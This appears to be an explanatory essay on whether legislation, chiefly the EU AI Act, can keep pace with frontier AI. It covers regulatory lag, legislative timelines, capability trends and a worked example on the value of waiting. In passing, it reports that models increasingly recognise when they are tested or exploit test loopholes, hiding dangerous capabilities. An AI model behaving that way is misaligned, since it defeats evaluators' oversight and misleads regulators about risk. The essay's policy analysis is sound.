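# Can legislation keep pace with frontier AI, and what happens when one jurisdiction legislates alone?

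## What is regulatory lag, and what does it mean to legislate alone?

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a technology and the enforcement of a law that fits it. For artificial intelligence the lag looks long, because developers release better models every few months while a major statute takes years. A law regulating the most capable models may therefore be out of date on the day it takes effect. If only one jurisdiction adopts the law, it may also fail to reach the developers of those models, who may work elsewhere and can stay there.

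*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, describes both regulatory lag and the problem of legislating alone. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Without international coordination, firms can also relocate to avoid stricter rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Both problems are most visible in the European Union, which in 2024 adopted the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI statute. Yet 64.5% of the 2024 models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures reproduced in the report.

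### Acting late and acting early

The definition of lag sets a high bar by requiring a rule that "fits" and is "enforced". A minister's speech does not end the lag, and neither does a statute whose duties nobody checks. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies much the same standard to robots. The lag ends with something like a changed legal obligation, a formal review, or material support for the workers affected, not with public statements or preliminary consultations.

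Regulatory lag is the time legal institutions take to respond to a change in technology. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than they can respond. The standard reference is Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), in which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives two reasons for the problem. Legislators write for a technology as it stands, as if it would not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. His example of a static statute involves no new invention. In 1990 the US Congress based states' clean-air duties on how far they were from meeting the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. The agency changed the standard in 1997, and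 the scale of duties no longer made sense. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, Marchant predicted that a twenty-year statute for a technology nobody yet understands would be "obsolete in six months".

Plenty of specialists agree with him. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found that most expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. They reached no strong consensus on whether the AI Act's approach would prove future-proof. (This is evidence of how common the belief is, and only weak evidence that it is true.)

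The Collingridge dilemma is older, and it concerns knowledge more than speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, set it out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can still steer it but does not know what harm it will do. But, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then other technologies have been built around it, and many of the companies and customers that have adapted to it will defend it.

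A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma. In practice, a legislature that shortens its lag by writing rules earlier has less information when it writes them. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

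Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, and he proposed remedies such as keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling point out that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect this part of his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation and finds that control often came late and then caught up. Cars are a typical case, since drivers were already using millions of heavily polluting ones when regulators began to clean them up. But the successes had favourable conditions, such as familiar pollutants or a small number of plants with competent operators. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and this is a fair description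 of general-purpose AI.

### Five stages of lag

It helps to split lag into stages, because a cure for one often does nothing for the next.

1. *Noticing* lasts until officials realise that something has changed which they may need to regulate. Bagby and Packin (2021), in *RegTech and Predictive Lawmaking*, argue that regulators' search for new activity often trails its first visible appearance. With AI the wait can be longer still, because a developer can use a model inside the company before outsiders know that it exists.
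2. *Drafting* runs from there to a published proposal. The drafters' picture of the technology largely sets at this point.
3. *Negotiating* runs from the proposal to an adopted text. Developers do not pause for it: *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that fewer than 100 days separated the launches of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Negotiators can revise the picture, though, as they did when they added general-purpose models to the AI Act.
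4. The *transition period* runs from adoption to the date when duties apply. Legislators build it in on purpose, so that companies can prepare and authorities can staff themselves.
5. *Enforcement* lasts from that date until an authority has found a breach and made somebody fix it.

The later stages of lawmaking can take longer than drafting and negotiating, which complaints about slow law tend to focus on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the final text dates from June 2024, so negotiation took about three years. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the main duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a date Liu takes from the amended text. That transition will have lasted more than four years. The technology keeps changing through all five stages. Whether a law fits therefore depends on how old its assumptions are when an authority applies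 it, and those assumptions are older than the adopted text.

Liu divides lag differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lag. Observational lag is the noticing stage, and institutional lag covers roughly the other four stages. Distributive lag is the delay before help reaches the people who lose out, which concerns welfare policy more than AI statutes.

### Models and compute

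The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. European law sets different duties for models and systems.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI models. There is little agreement on a more precise definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several approaches: capability relative to today's best models, capability to cause severe harm, the amount of computation used in training, and the sceptics'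 view that the term is just hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold and notes that the boundary moves with the technology. If a law defines frontier models by relative capability, the definition keeps up with the technology without amendment, but a company may not know in advance whether the law covers its next model. A fixed numerical threshold gives the company that certainty but becomes outdated as the technology advances.

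Legislators in Brussels and California based their thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while the similar unit FLOPS measures speed in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the total as a stock and the rate as a flow. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach it, and ten thousand such machines in parallel would take about twelve days. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

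### The layers of EU law and the AI Act

"EU law" on AI is several kinds of text, and they differ in who writes them and in how hard they are to change.

| Layer | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The Commission proposes; the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) agree the text | Binds directly in every member state |
| Delegated act | The Commission, within limits that the regulation sets | Binding, unless Parliament or Council objects |
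| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but authorities presume that a company following it complies |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and other interested parties | Voluntary; a signatory can use it to show compliance |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding; they explain how the Commission reads the law |

The idea is to put the stable parts of the law in the statute and the parts likely to go out of date in lower layers. In the European Commission's description, the AI Act sets results, and standards and codes supply the technical detail. Delegated acts are the most powerful shortcut, because they let the Commission amend "non-essential" parts of a statute without a new legislative procedure. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), finds the resulting loss of some democratic legitimacy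 tolerable because Parliament and Council can object to an act or revoke the power. Lower layers can also be slow. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Commission then gave the delay as a reason to postpone the AI Act's own rules.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems and GPAI models. The rules for systems depend mainly on how they are used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual sexual images. The next covers high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, and providers must assess and document these systems before selling them. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject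 to transparency duties, and most other systems have no new duties. Providers of GPAI models, whatever the models' use, must document them (with an exemption for some open-source models), respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as help with chemical weapons or escape from human control, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can change this threshold, exempt a model above it or designate one below it. National authorities supervise most systems, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models. Fines for GPAI providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

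### How acting alone makes lag worse, and the reverse

A jurisdiction legislates alone when it adopts duties that the other places where developers work have not adopted, or have adopted only in a much weaker form. Its law can still reach foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so the EU's leverage is access to its customers. A foreign developer can respond by following the European rules worldwide (one form of what scholars call the Brussels effect), by keeping a product out of Europe or selling a different version there, or by doing the regulated work where the rule does not apply (leakage).

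A jurisdiction that legislates alone bears the harm of a badly fitting rule by itself. Its users lose products or get them late, and its developers carry compliance costs that their rivals avoid. If every major jurisdiction had the same bad rule, all developers would carry the same burden and none would gain by being elsewhere. The benefits of a good rule, however, can spread beyond the jurisdiction that passes it. If a developer makes a model safer for Europe and sells the same model everywhere, users in the rest of the world benefit too. Lag makes a bad fit more likely, so the jurisdiction that legislates first is the most exposed to it.

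Jurisdictions could legislate together instead, but that takes longer. Bengio and colleagues warn of protracted negotiations among countries with different priorities, and of less room for regulatory experiments. Of the five stages, this lengthens negotiation, both for the original rule and for each update, since the same parties have to agree again. A single jurisdiction can correct itself faster. The Commission proposed its first substantive amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its main change, though, was to postpone duties, which is probably easier to agree on than new ones.

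Coordination does not have to slow every stage. In the volume edited by Marchant and colleagues, Kenneth Abbott proposes a framework convention, in which states set up common institutions and procedures for responding to new technologies. He expects the information states share this way to speed up national responses, especially in states with little regulatory capacity. That would shorten the noticing stage, even if negotiating took longer.

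Companies also react to rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists such reactions as one of four distinguishing features of emerging technologies, along with scarce early information, continual change and the possibility of extreme outcomes. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that overregulation can lead firms to move activity to less regulated places, or to design around a rule in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see. If that happens, the regulator also sees less of the technology, and the noticing stage of its next rule takes longer. Europe has less visibility to lose, since most frontier developers never worked there, and any loss would mainly affect its view of the products.

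## How fast do frontier AI capabilities move compared with a statute?

Measuring regulatory lag requires timing both the technology and the law. The law is easier to time because official journals date every step. Nobody keeps an official record of AI capability, and the researchers who measure it count quite different things.

### What the capability measures count

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one scale of general capability. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that feature gained about 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculates both rates by fitting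 a straight line to the models in each class that set a record at release. The size of the acceleration depends somewhat on when the analyst assumes it began. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 and got roughly 8 points a year before and 15 after.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November 2026, from the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line stood at about 168 that week, and its 90% prediction interval ended at about 174. The model therefore came some five months ahead of the trend, at the very edge of what the trend would lead one to expect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point. (Epoch also changed its statistical method that month, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average.)

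FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, is easier to interpret because the score is the share of problems solved. The best model solved about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The test went from nearly impossible to useless for measuring further progress in fourteen months, which is one reason to combine many tests in an index.

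METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 this was about two hours and 17 minutes.

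METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of an employee who knows the project.

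METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Drawing on coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at roughly a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. That change raises the horizon's annual growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 10. Press accounts of the update say the earlier chart already showed a doubling every four months, so the most recent change of speed is slight.

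A 50% success rate is low for anyone who has to rely on the result. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that coding agents could reliably complete tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. GPT-5 had already passed two hours in August 2025, but at a 50% success rate.

The longest horizons are also the least reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and human testers had timed only five of the 31 long tasks in the suite it was then using. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models moved less. The November suite has much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

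Successive doublings of the time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the refitted data, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If that is right, the recent doublings represent more progress than the earlier ones within the 2-to-30-minute range.

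### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Bengio and colleagues listed several plausible paths to 2030, including a plateau and a dramatic acceleration "if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself". Nine months later METR published evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

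METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a two-year transition period contains about as much progress as four years did before. The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

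The factor of two is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or by 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The figure for all developers is probably more useful to a legislature, since a statute covers all of them.

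Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect what "could accelerate other AI developers". In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think it was made to soften them, but a regulator reading the public version has little more than METR's judgement to go on. METR was also there by invitation, and Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks still come from the companies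 themselves.

Even an AI company can be late to notice how capable its own models have become. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

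Commentators disagree about how far to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive projection leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) is more guarded but also stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. The main question is whether gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to research judgement, and METR's November tests give some reason for doubt. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

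### How long statutes take

The natural starting point for the AI Act is 21 April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal, although work had begun earlier, with a white paper in February 2020. The later dates come from Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus. Comparing the Act with the other laws gives some idea of whether it was slow.

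| Law and milestone | Proposed | Date reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act enters into force | April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| AI Act: duties for GPAI models apply | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| AI Act: Commission can enforce those duties | April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| AI Act: rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| AI Act: rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |
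| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) applies | January 2012 | 25 May 2018 | 76 |
| Digital Services Act (EU) applies in full | December 2020 | 17 February 2024 | 38 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force | November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 8 |
| EU Digital COVID Certificate applies | March 2021 | 1 July 2021 | 3.5 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 takes effect | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
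| Take It Down Act (US): platforms' duties apply | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 16 |

The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, which is ordinary for a large EU digital law. The data protection regulation took 52 months and the Digital Services Act took 23. The AI Act stands out for the time between its adoption and its application. Under the original text, the rules for high-risk uses would have applied 63 months after the proposal, and those for products after 75 months. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses by another 16 months and those for products by another 12.

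The technical standards have been even slower, and their delay helped cause the postponement. The first one, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for GPAI models.

The EU can legislate quickly. Parliament and the member states agreed on the COVID certificate, a common format for proof of vaccination, testing or recovery, in about three months. But that law had three advantages that a statute on frontier AI lacks. Every government wanted it before the summer holidays, it solved a narrow problem, and it was to expire after a year.

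The two American laws look quick partly because the count leaves out earlier bills. California's legislature had passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and members of Congress had introduced an earlier version of the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, in June 2024. Both laws took about 23 months from the introduction of those earlier bills. That is still well under half the time from the AI Act's proposal to enforceable GPAI duties, and perhaps a fairer benchmark for a fast statute than the twelve months in the table.

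### From entry into force to enforcement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and enforcement of its GPAI rules began on 2 August 2026. Over those 24 months, the highest ECI score rose by about 32 points, from 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5). Thirteen models set new records during that period, about one every eight weeks.

Two years at 14 points a year would account for only 28 of the 32 points gained. The rest comes from the switch to reasoning models in September 2024, which started nearly five points above the older trend line. Nobody following the index when the Act was adopted would have expected this. The best score rose by about 4 points in the sixteen months between GPT-4's release and the Act's entry into force, and even at the old rate of 6 points a year, another 32 would have taken more than five years. Legislators set the transition period while progress,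 at least on this measure, was slow.

The record score also kept rising after the Commission's enforcement powers began, gaining more than 11 points in fourteen weeks to reach 174. Even quick amendments face this problem. The record rose by about 9 points in the eight months between the proposal of the Digital Omnibus and its entry into force.

Over the same 24 months, METR's time horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four. That difference is a good reason not to express legislative delay as a single amount of AI progress.

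Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks no such conversion is possible. Measuring the size of a leap requires a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. On his view, a rise of 32 points is not eight times as much progress as a rise of 4. That seems right, and it weakens any claim about the size of the gap. But the order of the models, their release dates and the count of thirteen records do not depend on equal steps.

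Bengio and colleagues also compare cycles when they describe the mismatch, which they put at months for AI systems and years for legislation. They add that evidence about risk is also slow to accumulate. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a legislature waits for better evidence, that evidence may concern models that developers have already replaced.

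### Capability, use and harm

None of these measures tracks what AI does in practice, which is ultimately what a statute is about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore set a record on the index even if an employer would not yet trust it with the job.

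At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Adoption was uneven, however. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the rate was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are, so the trend in harm can't be compared with the dates in the table.

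Which measure matters also depends on the rule. For the AI Act's high-risk rules, the number of employers and banks that have bought a system matters more than whether the best model scores 162 or 174. Capability is much more relevant to the duties on GPAI models with systemic risk, because that category exists to cover the most capable models.

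## Does fast progress show that legislation cannot keep up?

One simple argument that legislation on frontier AI is bound to fail is based on comparing the release dates of new models with the dates of new laws.

1. Frontier capabilities change within months.
2. A major statute takes years to write, apply and enforce.
3. A rule works only if it fits the technology it governs.
4. Statutes on frontier AI will therefore fit badly by the time anyone enforces them, and so they will not work.

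Wallach and Marchant (2019) are the most pessimistic. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, they expect ordinary lawmaking to produce either no regulation or bad regulation. In their view, governments that follow their usual procedures finish after new applications have begun to affect society, while those that hurry adopt rules that are obsolete almost at once. They attribute the delay to the procedures and safeguards that modern lawmaking requires. A parliament could save time by skipping public consultation, but few people would want it to. Wallach's later work with Reuel and Kaspersen is less hostile to statutes. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* treats non-binding "soft law" as a stand-in while binding international rules are missing.

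The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a good example of what the pessimists fear. Congress wanted copyright owners to be paid for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes, so it wrote the Act for tapes. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses points out in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that people later did most of their digital copying over the internet, and the Act gave the owners nothing for it.

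Even so, the fact that AI capabilities change within months doesn't by itself show that legislation cannot keep up. A rule has to fit whatever its text refers to, which may be a use, an injury, a type of company or a number of arithmetic operations, and these don't all change at the same speed.

### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI capabilities are improving quickly but think this matters less than it seems. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow because a hospital or a bank has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new tool. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity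 because their owners first had to reorganise production around it. If most harm comes from use, legislators have about as long to respond as people and organisations take to adopt the technology.

Some economic evidence supports this. In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman notes that workers adopted AI rapidly but productivity growth did not rise, and that estimates of AI's future effect on that growth range from 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. But productivity is an indirect guide to harm, because a fraudster can do a lot of damage with AI without making any company more productive.

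Legal problems can also arise before a technology spreads. *Distinguishing law and behavioral change* (2006), a blog post, gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. The first case about harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, about five years before the birth of the first child conceived through IVF. Courts also heard disputes about railroads well before most people or goods travelled by rail.

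Some harms need hardly any adoption. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI governance) think that a developer who released a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law, yet might have caused significant harm. A few skilled attackers could have been enough to cause it. Slow adoption therefore gives legislators time to write rules on hiring or credit, but not much time to write rules on what one model lets an attacker do.

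### The law already in force

Existing law can apply to AI without a statute written for it, just as killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other US federal documents that already bear on AI, besides court cases and consumer protection powers. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses complains that people who say the law cannot "keep up" rarely define the phrase.

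In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, uses this point to argue for restraint. Dickinson largely agrees with the pessimists about technology-specific statutes. Legislators lack the scattered, practical knowledge that a detailed rule requires, and the companies with the most at stake are the best organised to shape it. Once a rule exists, agencies face procedural burdens that make it hard to update, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. Dickinson concludes that the law should not try to keep pace with technology at all. Tort, contract, property and fraud law need no forecast, because courts apply them to injuries that have already happened. Under Dickinson's approach, new technologies should be legal by default, with remedies for any harm they cause.

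His main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 1986 the US Congress, with skilled hackers in mind, made it a crime to access certain government computers without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In 1996 it extended the Act to practically every computer connected to the internet. Once office workers had such computers, prosecutors and employers could plausibly argue that an employee who checked social media against company policy had broken a federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three.

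This is good evidence against the statute but weaker evidence for Dickinson's alternative. The courts repaired the Act, but only 35 years after Congress passed it, and lower courts had disagreed about its meaning for decades. Judge-made law can go out of date too. Bennett Moses describes how American courts in the 1840s made railroad workers bear the risk of workplace accidents, partly because the courts thought the workers were best placed to prevent them. Power brakes and automatic couplers later gave the railroads more control over safety than their staff had. But the liability rule gave the railroads little reason to buy these devices, and in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. It took a statute in 1893 to require the equipment and to stop companies that lacked it from using the old liability rule as a defence.

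Dickinson's approach also depends on courts being able to remedy the harm afterwards. They often can when the harm comes from a misleading chatbot or a biased loan decision. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, a judgment against its developer would come too late for the victims, and the damages would probably exceed what the company could pay.

### Fit and speed

Bennett Moses does not think speed is the main problem. She sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four kinds: a new activity may need its own rule, people may not know how an existing rule applies, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may disappear. Only the first resembles the usual picture of a law that comes too late. Many inventions cause no legal problems (her example is the electric can opener).

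The effect of barbed wire on American grazing law shows that a law can stop serving its purpose even when nobody has been slow to act. Some states wanted to let cattle roam, so they allowed farmers to claim for damage only if they had put up a proper fence, which was expensive. Barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large areas, and the same statutes no longer kept the range open.

A law can also be passed quickly and still fit the problem badly. Deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, appeared in 2017, and by the end of 2019 Virginia, California and China had all adopted rules against them. Liu, Maas and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* that these first laws dealt with particular uses, such as pornography, and that critics found them full of loopholes. They compare such lawmaking to whack-a-mole. They also suspected that machine-written text,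 which the debate about fake videos had neglected, might be more useful to political manipulators.

A rule must therefore fit its technology, but fast progress undermines that fit only for provisions that depend on something progress changes. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that scores 174 on Epoch AI's index as for one that scores 130. A numerical threshold chosen to single out the most capable models may stop doing so as models improve.

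Pessimists reply that legislators cannot tell in advance which provisions will age. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only known way to stop stations interfering with each other was to give each its own frequency. From the 1940s, engineers developed ways for several transmitters to share a frequency. Although neutral wording helps, Bennett Moses points out that a drafter in 1927 could not have written a rule that was both effective and neutral between techniques.

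### The option to wait

If legislators cannot yet tell which rules will last, they might do better to wait until they can. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, bases this argument on the financial concept of a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that can postpone building a factory until it knows the demand has a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts to build. Similarly, a legislature that passes a statute it cannot easily undo gives up the chance to pass a better-informed one. The benefits of acting now have to outweigh that loss as well as the law's ordinary burdens.

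This does not favour waiting in every case. Fagan and Khan list the conditions under which an earlier model, by Parisi and others, recommends delay:

- lawmakers cannot recover what they spend on making the law
- the legal environment is becoming more certain
- the rule will be worth more later than it is now
- its immediate benefits are small

*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats vagueness as a kind of flexibility and concludes that the less precise a law is, the less legislators should delay it. On this reasoning, they could enact a general duty of care earlier than a detailed technical rule.

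Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Lawmaking is certainly expensive. It is doubtful that waiting brings certainty, because models now often recognise when they are being tested, which makes dangerous capabilities harder to detect. The two sides dispute whether the immediate benefits are small. Rinehart answers critics who say the risks are too great for delay by pointing to existing legal tools, and adds that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. But detecting a danger helps only if there is time to respond, which depends on how fast the legislature can act.

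### A worked example

Suppose a parliament can pass a finished bill now at a cost to society of 10. There is a 0.2 probability that the risk is real, in which case the bill would prevent a harm of 100. If the parliament waits, it will learn whether the risk is real and can then pass a law only if it is, at the same cost of 10. But if the risk is real, there is a probability *q* that the harm occurs before the parliament acts.

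Acting now costs 10 for certain. Never acting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the parliament waits and the risk is not real, it pays nothing. If the risk is real, it suffers the harm of 100 with chance *q* and otherwise pays 10 for the law. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 18*q*.

When nothing can strike early, waiting costs 2, which is 8 less than acting now. That saving is the value of the option to wait. Waiting and acting now cost the same when 2 + 18*q* = 10, so acting now is better once *q* exceeds about 0.44.

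The chance *q* depends on how long the parliament would take to get a later law into force. Assume that a real risk is equally likely to strike at any moment and takes five years on average. Even if the evidence arrived tomorrow, the speeds of some actual laws would then give these results:

| Time until the later law works | Law that took this long | *q* | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
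| 8 months | Digital Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| 23 months | California's SB 53, counted from the earlier bill | 0.32 | 7.7 |
| 63 months | AI Act, proposal to enforceable GPAI duties | 0.65 | 13.7 |

The break-even point is a lawmaking time of a little under three years. A parliament as quick as the EU was with the Digital Omnibus should wait, while one that needs as long as the AI Act took should pass the bill it has. Here, slow lawmaking weakens the case for waiting, although pessimists cite it as a reason not to legislate.

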